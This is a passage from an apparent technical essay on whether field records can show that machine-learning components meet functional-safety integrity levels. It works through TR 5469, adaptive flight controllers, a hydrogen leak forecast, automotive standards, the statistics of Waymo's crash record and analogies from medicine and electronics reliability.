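The assessor would have to argue for Class II in the same way for the factory's own network, which is also A1. According to TR 5469, the test data should cover every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of each. Where the requirements are moderately strict, Annex C suggests pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs together in at least one test. If the factory varies clothing, posture, lighting, direction and speed, with four values of each, there are 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair.

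Sixteen clean tests are very weak statistical evidence, because they show with 95% confidence only that the miss probability is at most 17%. At ten approaches an hour, with every miss counted as dangerous, the SIL 2 limit allows one miss in ten million approaches, and showing this at the same confidence takes 30 million clean approaches. The assessor would want evidence from both the tests and ordinary approaches, because the 16 tests could expose a weakness that ordinary approaches would rarely trigger, even in an enormous sample.

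The other way to reduce the number is to change the design. TR 5469 describes three architectures that reduce a system's dependence on the network: a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a problem, a supervisor that keeps the network's output within safe limits, and several networks whose outputs are combined. If a conventional sensor caught 999 of every 1,000 people the network missed, the network's miss probability could be as high as 10⁻⁴, and 30,000 clean approaches would be enough. The factory would have to measure that catch rate on people the network actually misses, because both devices may tend to miss the same people.

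### Aircraft that adapt in flight

Ladkin doubts that TR 5469's description of an AI subsystem is general enough. As Ladkin reconstructs it, a conventional algorithm queries a model that contains knowledge about some subject, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle. The emergency stop fits this description fairly well, because the network determines only whether a person is near, and conventional software acts on the result.

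Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself while it runs, does not fit the description of machine learning as a model queried for predictions. Ladkin traces the early work to a DC-10 that lost its flight controls in 1989, leaving the crew to steer with engine thrust. NASA later flew an MD-11 airliner by thrust alone. In the early 2000s it tested a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with a neural network that was meant to let the pilot fly normally after some control surfaces had stopped working. The controller sends commands to the actuators, sensors measure how the aircraft moves, and the controller uses those measurements to determine its next command. The network is part of the controller, and a wrong command can cause harm directly.

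Ladkin's conclusion that the report doesn't adequately address adaptive controllers seems right, although some of the criticism depends on wording that differs from the published edition. Ladkin quotes a division into "an algorithm and a model", whereas the published text divides AI into a model and its parameters, which describes a neural controller well enough. The published text also gives prediction only as an example of an output. But its main diagram omits feedback loops, according to a note in the text. The classification table also allows learning in operation only at level D, so it doesn't cover a controller that adapts in flight and affects safety.

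Feedback also makes it harder to count trials. A controller's error changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next input, so successive commands are not independent. An engineer would have to count each whole flight as one trial, much as one run of an operating system counts as a single input. If the network keeps what it learned on one flight, the next flight starts with a different controller.

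Ladkin proposes assessing models by other properties, including accuracy (whether the answers agree with the real world) and traceability (whether the model can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them). A neural network may have either, both or neither. Experience is one way to determine accuracy, so a field record would clearly be relevant. However, Ladkin requires an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs within its operating range, which no finite record can show. A SIL limit is less strict because it permits rare failures. Ladkin leaves open how to express this accuracy requirement in terms of risk.

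Ladkin also cites research on networks that behave differently depending on the order of their training data. Two networks trained on the same data may therefore need separate field records.

### A hydrogen forecast outside the safety function

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) shows how engineers trying to follow TR 5469 treat "proven in use". It describes the design of a warning system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. Conventional sensors and logic trigger an emergency shutdown at that concentration, and the AI system is meant to warn operators earlier. A group of neural networks estimates the size of a leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings, and a second model forecasts how the gas will spread.

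Flehmig and colleagues interpret TR 5469 as suggesting an adapted version of "proven in use". The evidence they list for it is essentially what IEC 61508 already requires, and TR 5469 itself adds little beyond its remark about a novel approach and its subclause on statistics.

They call proven in use well defined for conventional software, but this overstates the case, since the 2010 edition sends software suppliers to a clause that excludes software. They say it is "an open question" whether proven in use transfers directly to AI, and they don't rely on it. Instead, they apply the general principles for avoiding systematic faults to training and testing, monitor the model while it runs, and keep the model outside the shutdown function, at level D.

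The results support the decision to keep the machine learning model out of the safety function. The data came from 32 tests, ten of them computer simulations, in a channel 5.8 metres long rather than on a ship. The forecast concentration was wrong by about 1.8 percentage points on average, nearly half the 4% that triggers the shutdown, so a forecast of 3% could easily precede a flammable mixture.

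Level D is debatable, though, because it requires that the AI has no effect on the safety function. This system is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. That changes how often the shutdown has to act, which is the example TR 5469 gives for level C. Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand, and a reassuring forecast might make them wait. At level C, existing standards alone would not be enough for a Class II model, and the model could not keep learning in operation.

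The arrangement lets a field record accumulate without anyone depending on the forecast, like running the factory's network beside the light curtain. Where there are sensors, they soon show whether each forecast was right. But only leaks count as trials. It would take 299 leaks without a seriously wrong forecast to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are seriously wrong, and a safely run port should not have that many leaks.

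### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, which engineers are to use together with the applicable functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. According to BSI, the reason for the project is that existing general standards don't comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI difficult for industries to adopt.

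The specification is not finished. Serbia's standards institute reports that voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still describe TS 22440 as a committee draft in October. The scopes of Parts 1 and 2 mention processes, methods and architectures but not service experience, so it is unclear from them whether a field record will count towards approval.

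The US National Academies also treated the subject as unfinished in their 2025 study, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*. It sets out a research agenda rather than criteria an assessor could use to accept a component.

### Aircraft and cars

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983, a process for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The drafts concentrate on models that finish learning before they enter service. An installed network would therefore stay the same between updates, which any claim based on service history requires. Most of the assurance would still come from controlling the development process, as under DO-178C.

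Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that they use it alongside ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in a system that works as designed, such as a camera system that can't detect pedestrians in fog. Most misses by a trained network are of this kind.

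ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the evidence for an assurance argument. Field experience is also useful during development. Developers derive safety requirements partly from insufficiencies they discover in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). One well-documented failure can be enough to derive a requirement, even if the number of operating hours behind it is unknown. But if developers then retrain the network to meet the requirement, they may have to restart the count of failure-free hours.

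*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concerns the overall safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Under UL 4600, developers attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, to the claims in this argument. If field data cross a threshold, the claim is in doubt and the developers have to revisit it.

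It takes much less field data to cast doubt on a claimed low failure rate than to confirm it. Suppose a developer claims at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Confirming the claim with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a failure. But if two failures occur in the first million hours, the claim is hard to believe, because a system that met it would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more failures in that time. An indicator that compares failures with the claimed rate can therefore warn developers early, although only after the failures have happened.

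A newer project aims to set numerical targets. 王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that China has started work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. According to Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards research institute, the key figure for autonomous driving is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems.

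That is ten times the SIL 1 limit, so Li presumably includes failures that wouldn't injure anyone. The rate can at least be checked against field records before a large deployment. A thousand cars driving an hour a day would accumulate the necessary 30,000 failure-free hours in a month. If ten subsystems were each allowed a tenth of that rate, each would need 300,000 failure-free hours, or about ten months with the same fleet.

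## The safety record of driverless cars

A small fleet can check within months whether a system meets a target of one failure per 10,000 hours. Road deaths are far rarer, at about one per 92 million miles of driving in the United States, or one per 3.7 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Driverless cars are now the largest public source of field evidence on a system built around trained networks, and nearly all the evidence with a known mileage comes from one company, Waymo.

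### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, the number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse is

n = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

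The figure assumes that nobody dies, which even a very good car can't guarantee. A car five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars must drive to show an improvement when some deaths do occur. If the human rate is H and the cars' true rate is λ, the upper bound should fall below H after about

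n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))² miles.

If driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test based on deaths would need 5 billion miles to have an even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. Tests based on injuries or crashes need far fewer miles because these happen much more often than deaths.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
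|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release. They seem to have been right about that, because the miles came from commercial service instead. Their hypothetical fleet would drive 22 million miles a year, while Waymo's cars drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026.

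### The comparisons so far

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), the first peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers, covered 7.1 million driverless miles. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. The reduction is 85%, but it is based on about three driverless crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes across all operators, gives the reduction as 80%, which would mean four crashes rather than three.

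A second paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the work to 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to Boing Boing (2025). At the rate Waymo uses today for human drivers, that would be about two such crashes instead of 12, so the 95% interval for the reduction would be roughly 40% to 98%.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies sent to NHTSA and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with police data on human drivers in the same areas. They took the mileage from Waymo's own publications because no national rule requires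 companies to report it.

Waymo's own newest data cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car.

| Source | Miles (millions) | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
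|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 | Any injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% | 56–97% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
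| Waymo | 271.3 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

Teoh and colleagues published their intervals. The other intervals can be calculated from the crash counts by treating the human rate as exactly known, which introduces little error because human drivers cover billions of miles. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious or fatal crashes instead of 58.

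The count of three serious crashes could still rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report says so, and leaves the case out if it can't get the report before publication. This matters most for recent crashes, and Waymo's cars drove more than a third of their total miles in the last six months of the record. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

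### Choosing the human drivers

A fair benchmark has to cover human driving in the same places and count crashes in the same way. Waymo starts with police records and mileage from the areas where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure for those crashes by 0.68. It then weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

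Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. A driverless fleet's operator counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the right human benchmark is crashed vehicles per mile. Using crashes per mile instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from geography, because Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanised area and don't weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives.

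Waymo's latest overall injury rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, since its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the size of the reduction a lot, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that eliminates the reduction.

Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive more at night than people do, the comparison makes them look somewhat less safe than they are.

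### What critics dispute

The precision of a comparison between driverless cars and human drivers depends on how many crashes the smaller group has had, not on its share of national traffic, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, therefore makes a weak argument when it objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% of the distance Americans drive in a year (The Verge Today, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*).

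The objection about empty cars is stronger. A human-driven car always has somebody in it who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 involving occupied cars. If the empty cars had produced injuries as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. An assessor who wants to know how well the car drives should make this correction, but a city that wants fewer injuries need not, because it benefits from the cars being empty.

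The results also vary between cities. Teoh and colleagues found crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes. The San Francisco figure is based on 25, which gives an interval of roughly 4% to 58% lower. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there, partly because the benchmarks differ and partly because the outcomes do.

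Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The results also don't extend to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every operator by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, but without mileage it can't measure how often any operator's cars crash.

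### Deaths

Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but people have died in crashes involving them. The first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. A Waymo was also involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025.

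At the 2013 rate, 271.3 million miles of American driving would produce about three deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would produce 3.6 deaths over the same distance. Both rates are national averages that include freeways, and they count people killed, so a crash that kills several people counts several times.

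In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. But its serious-injury category includes deaths and contains three crashes, so Waymo has counted at most three fatal ones. Two are known from the news, so the number is probably two or three, unless a missing police report has kept another out of the data. The table gives the 95% bound for zero, two and three fatal crashes.

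| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to the human 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 136 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 285 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 351 million |

The record up to June doesn't quite show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. A fleet with the human rate would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes, and a 15% chance of three or fewer. The evidence clearly leans towards the cars being safer. At their pace in early 2026, they would reach the 285 million miles required with two fatal crashes in about a month, and the 351 million required with three in about five months. Another fatal crash would raise the requirement.

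The human figure is uncertain. Almost a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour, and none of Waymo's did. Slower roads are usually less deadly, so human drivers on Waymo's routes might have had fewer than six fatal crashes. But those routes probably have more pedestrians, which could raise the number.

An engineer looking for dangerous failures would leave out the San Francisco crash, because a stationary car hit from behind hasn't failed. Other drivers seem to cause most of Waymo's crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be the main or possibly the main contributor in 10 of 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But anyone who excludes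 such crashes from Waymo's record must also exclude them from the human record, and police data often don't allow that.

### From injuries to deaths

Injury crashes give firm results sooner because there are many more of them. By the benchmarks above, human drivers have about 170 injury crashes for every fatal one. With x crashes on record, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate. That is about 14% for 183 injury crashes, but two or three fatal crashes are too few for a useful estimate.

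Fatal crashes may not have fallen as much as injury crashes. If they had also fallen by 82%, Waymo's cars would have been expected to have about one instead of six. If they had fallen by 95%, like serious crashes, the expected number would be 0.3. The actual number, two or three, is higher than either prediction, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be chance, especially for the first prediction.

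There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths with driverless cars than with human drivers. The software doesn't speed and can't be impaired by alcohol, and Waymo requires passengers to wear seat belts. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence, but they cover only crashes that involved human drivers, and driverless cars may cause deaths in other ways.

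The benefit also varies by crash type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, where the Waymo is often the car in front. A fall in total injury crashes therefore predicts a fall in deaths only if the crash types that improved are the ones that cause most deaths. For example, a rare perception fault that appears only at high speed might not noticeably increase a total of 183 injury crashes, yet still cause most of the deaths. Injury data make a large increase in deaths unlikely on the streets where Waymo already drives, but they can't rule out such a fault.

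### Many versions in one total

Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases. It argues that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and that researchers evaluating older safety features, such as automatic braking, also pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole, but a proven-in-use claim is about a particular version.

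A bad release could easily go unnoticed in the total. If a release doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles before it was replaced, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, which is half the normal chance variation in a total of that size.

The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, so a release running on every car could build up a useful record of its own for some outcomes. Showing that it causes serious crashes no more often than human drivers do takes 14 million miles without one, or less than a month of driving. Showing the same for fatal crashes takes 136 million miles without one, or about eight months, and the software will probably have changed by then. Any claim about deaths must therefore rely partly on the records of older versions, despite the difficulties of applying one version's record to another.

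Waymo says that it justifies each release by its safety case, not by the crash comparison, which serves as a check afterwards. If the fleet's injury rate has stayed low over many releases that each passed the same approval process, that is evidence that the process works, but weaker evidence that the next release is safe.

### New places and remote help

Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles account for 89% of the total miles, and Atlanta for 3%. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

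None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its cars had trouble with flooding from heavy rain, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

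The comparison also excludes freeways, as it covers only surface streets. Between 11 April and 18 May 2026, 13 Waymo cars reportedly drove into closed or active freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area after failing to recognise the closures, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page. An assessor who applied the 82% reduction to freeways would have had no data to support this and would not have expected the fault.

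The record also reflects the work of remote human agents, whom a car can ask for information when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo says the agents have helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry practice. The record can support a safety claim about the whole service, including the agents, but that claim could stop holding if the company gave each agent many more cars or the mobile network went down. The published crash data don't show how often the agents' answers prevented a crash, so nobody outside the company can work out how safe the cars would be without them.

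### Stopped school buses

In Austin, Waymo's cars have driven 21 million miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had between three and four over that distance. Over part of the same period, the cars repeatedly broke the rules that protect children around school buses. According to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks incidents for attorneys, the city's school district documented more than 20 violations in 2025. Waymo then issued software recalls over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

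This failure is systematic, because every car runs the same software, and it is dangerous even when no child is in the road. But it hardly affects a crash record. If one violation in 100 led to a child being hit, 20 violations would still have an 82% chance of causing no injury. The operational profile also matters, since a record from the summer holidays would include almost no school buses.

The two records give very different failure rates. If we assume an average speed of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars had run for about 11 million hours by June 2026. Three serious crashes in that time put the rate below 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, which is within the SIL 2 limit. In Austin, the cars had run for about 840,000 hours. Twenty bus violations in that time is a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds even the SIL 1 limit without counting any other kind of dangerous failure.

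Neither figure is an official rating of the whole car, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on which events are logged. The crash record was accurate, but the school district found the fault by watching for the behaviour itself.

A recall can correct the mistake in every car with one update, which is not possible with human drivers. As after any fix, the count of correct stops then starts again from zero, and 299 in a row would show with 95% confidence that the cars now illegally pass fewer than one in 100 stopped buses.

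### The car and its networks

Waymo's record supports a fairly strong claim that its whole system of cars, software and remote staff has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets of a few American cities. The same data support only a tentative version of that claim for deaths.

The crash record supports almost no conclusions about the networks inside the cars. Let m be the rate at which a network makes a dangerous error, such as missing a pedestrian, and c the share of those errors that end in an injury crash. The record limits only the product, m × c. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, or one every 59,000 hours. Even if perception errors caused all of them, the network could have erred once every 59,000 hours and caused an injury each time, or erred every hour while other sensors, conventional software, remote agents, alert pedestrians or luck prevented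 an injury crash after all but one of every 59,000 errors.

This may not matter to the car's passengers, who rely on the combination, but it matters when somebody uses the network elsewhere. Suppose the factory bought a pedestrian detector from a driverless car with an excellent record and connected it to the robot's emergency stop. The detector would have one camera instead of a car's full set of sensors and no support from a remote agent, and in the second case above it would fail to detect somebody every hour.

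A developer could measure m by comparing the network's output with the car's other sensors and logging every disagreement, much as the factory can with its light curtain. The log would be a field record of the component, which crash counts can't replace. Waymo's published data don't include such a log.

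## Whether safety can be shown without knowing how a component fails

Suppose a developer did publish such a log, and it showed very few dangerous errors by the pedestrian detector. A factory could then argue for using the detector in its emergency stop, even though nobody knows why the remaining errors happen. The argument needs five premises:

1. What matters for safety is how often a component fails dangerously, not how it fails.
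2. A field record can put an upper limit on that rate.
3. Future use will resemble the use in the record.
4. Somebody notices and records the dangerous failures.
5. Gathering the record doesn't itself expose people to an unacceptable risk.

Premise 2 holds for modest rates, but few fleets accumulate enough hours for SIL 3 or SIL 4. Premise 3 can stop holding after a retraining or a new rule about jackets. Premise 4 is usually false for a network unless a second device checks it. Premise 5 holds when a working light curtain is also in place, but on public roads it depends on how confident the developers could be before driving began.

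### Is the rate all that matters?

Premise 1 is plausible because a worker hit by the robot suffers the same injury whether or not anyone can explain the failure. If two components will fail equally often in the same use, knowing how one of them fails doesn't make it safer.

An average rate doesn't show who bears the risk, though. Suppose the network that triggers an emergency stop misses a person in one of every 10,000 approaches. The misses might be spread across everyone, or they might all involve a visiting technician who uses a wheelchair, makes one in 10,000 of the approaches, and is never detected. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the emergency stop is not safe for the technician. An assessor could set a maximum miss rate for each group of people, but would first have to know which groups to consider.

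Kläs and colleagues want numerical targets for trained components, but they pair the target with a separate argument that developers have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Otherwise, a developer with a lenient target could leave in a fault that would be easy to fix.

Even setting the target requires more than counting failures. In their stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues treat any use outside the intended conditions as certain to fail. If such use makes up 0.05% of the total, the highest miss probability allowed in testing falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. Estimating that 0.05% depends partly on expert judgement. Possible errors in the test labels also lower the limit. If one label in 1,000 could be wrong, and out-of-scope use is ignored, the component must have fewer than 64 misses in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149.

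Morikawa and Matsubara argue that proven-in-use evidence should be acceptable for machine learning because many safety standards already accept it for other components. This argument is weak, since those standards attach conditions that a neural network may not meet. Morikawa and Matsubara also score five approaches on cost and difficulty, and proven in use ties for the best score. But it gets the worst possible mark for the work needed after retraining, because it requires the software to stay identical. The paper recommends assessing the development process and measuring the dangerous failure rate instead.

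### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides a better argument for premise 1. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for over half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they relied on evidence that the drug worked. Some writers conclude that hospitals should judge diagnostic software by its accuracy too, and that insisting on explanations could lead to deaths.

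Theories about mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it, but more of them developed the disease than in the comparison group. Engineers can make similar mistakes, as the developers of Ariane 4's software did when they left a variable unprotected.

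These cases are good reasons to trust a careful test over a plausible story. They give less reason to trust field records, because the evidence that corrected the doctors came from randomised trials. In such trials, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or an alternative, so the groups differ on average only in what they receive. They also decide in advance which outcomes to count, and then follow up the patients. A field record usually has none of these safeguards.

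A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withheld that care from patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on it.

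Random assignment matters less if the factory counts only misses, because a miss is a failure regardless of what would have happened otherwise. It matters more if the factory counts injuries, or if supervisors choose where to use the network. If they use it only in well-lit halls, its record will look better than it would elsewhere.

Medicine also tolerates much higher risks. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its probability is one in 1,000. A seriously ill patient may reasonably accept that risk in exchange for treatment. At ten approaches an hour, a network that misses one person in 1,000 would miss someone every 100 hours on average, and those people would get no medical benefit in return. The drug also stays the same compound from year to year, while developers may retrain the network every month.

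Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a model can be accurate without being opaque. For data such as medical histories or criminal records, Rudin argues, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. A short list of rules based on age and criminal history, for example, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Interpretable models are harder to build for camera images. Rudin describes networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but an engineer who knows which example a network matched still doesn't know all the ways it can fail to detect a person.

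Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that preferring accurate but opaque systems may harm patients, because the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret the output. This objection is weaker for an emergency stop, whose output opens a relay without anyone having to interpret it, but it still applies to the engineers who must decide what to do after a failure.

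### What a mechanism adds to a count

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) quotes a stricter condition from the economist Sheila Dow, that a probability is measurable only if we know the possible outcomes and the structure that produces them, "either by logic or by empirical analysis". A field record could meet this condition, but only if it establishes that the structure is stable as well as how often failures occur. The paper concludes that a safety argument for machine learning needs qualitative reasoning alongside its numbers.

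Knowledge of the mechanism can help predict failures in new conditions. An engineer who knows that heavy currents weld relay contacts can foresee trouble at twice the rated current without testing it. For the network, the engineer has to stage approaches under the new conditions and count again.

Knowing how a component fails can also help engineers predict wear-out. The test of 70 fans couldn't show when their bearings would wear out. But if an engineer opened a few fans after their 200 hours and found 5% of the permissible wear, they could predict that the bearings would reach their limit at about 4,000 hours, assuming steady wear. A neural network's weights don't wear out, but its performance can still decline as its camera ages and its surroundings change.

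Causes shared by many units are a more serious problem for a count. Suppose 1,000 factories run the same network for a year without a dangerous failure. Together they have 8.76 million hours, so 3/T gives an upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 limit. This assumes failures in different factories are independent. Now suppose the most likely trigger is one that would reach every factory at once, such as a new style of jacket from a common supplier. For that kind of failure, the fleet has provided only one year of evidence, or 8,760 hours. The bound rises to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 34 times the SIL 1 limit.

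The count looks the same in both cases, so an assessor needs other evidence to tell which triggers the factories share. An engineer can ask whether the relays' contacts came from one batch. Every copy of a neural network has the same weights, and nobody has a complete list of triggers.

Repair is also easier when the cause is known. If an engineer finds that the contacts weld because the current is too high, she can add a fuse to limit the current and confirm with a few measurements that it works. Developers who retrain a network after a miss may correct its output on that image without fixing whatever caused the miss, so they need a new record to see how well the repair worked.

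### The electronics handbooks

Electronics is a test of how well past failure rates apply to new equipment when the failure mechanisms have not been studied. The US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 lists failure rates for types of parts, based largely on past failure data. Engineers adjust these rates for conditions such as temperature and add them up to predict how often new equipment will fail.

The predictions have often been poor. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports a survey of American defence systems in which the predicted mean time between failures was between 1.2 and 218 times as long as the one demonstrated in tests or service. The predictions were also an unreliable guide to which system was better.

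This is evidence against premise 3 more than against premise 1. The handbook's rates came from older parts in other equipment, and adding them up leaves out failures caused by poor assembly, design mistakes or software. Most of these errors would have been avoided by counting failures of the finished equipment in actual use, which is how they were found in the survey. So the factory shouldn't take a detector's failure rate from a car and enter it in a calculation for a robot.

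### Testing around each example

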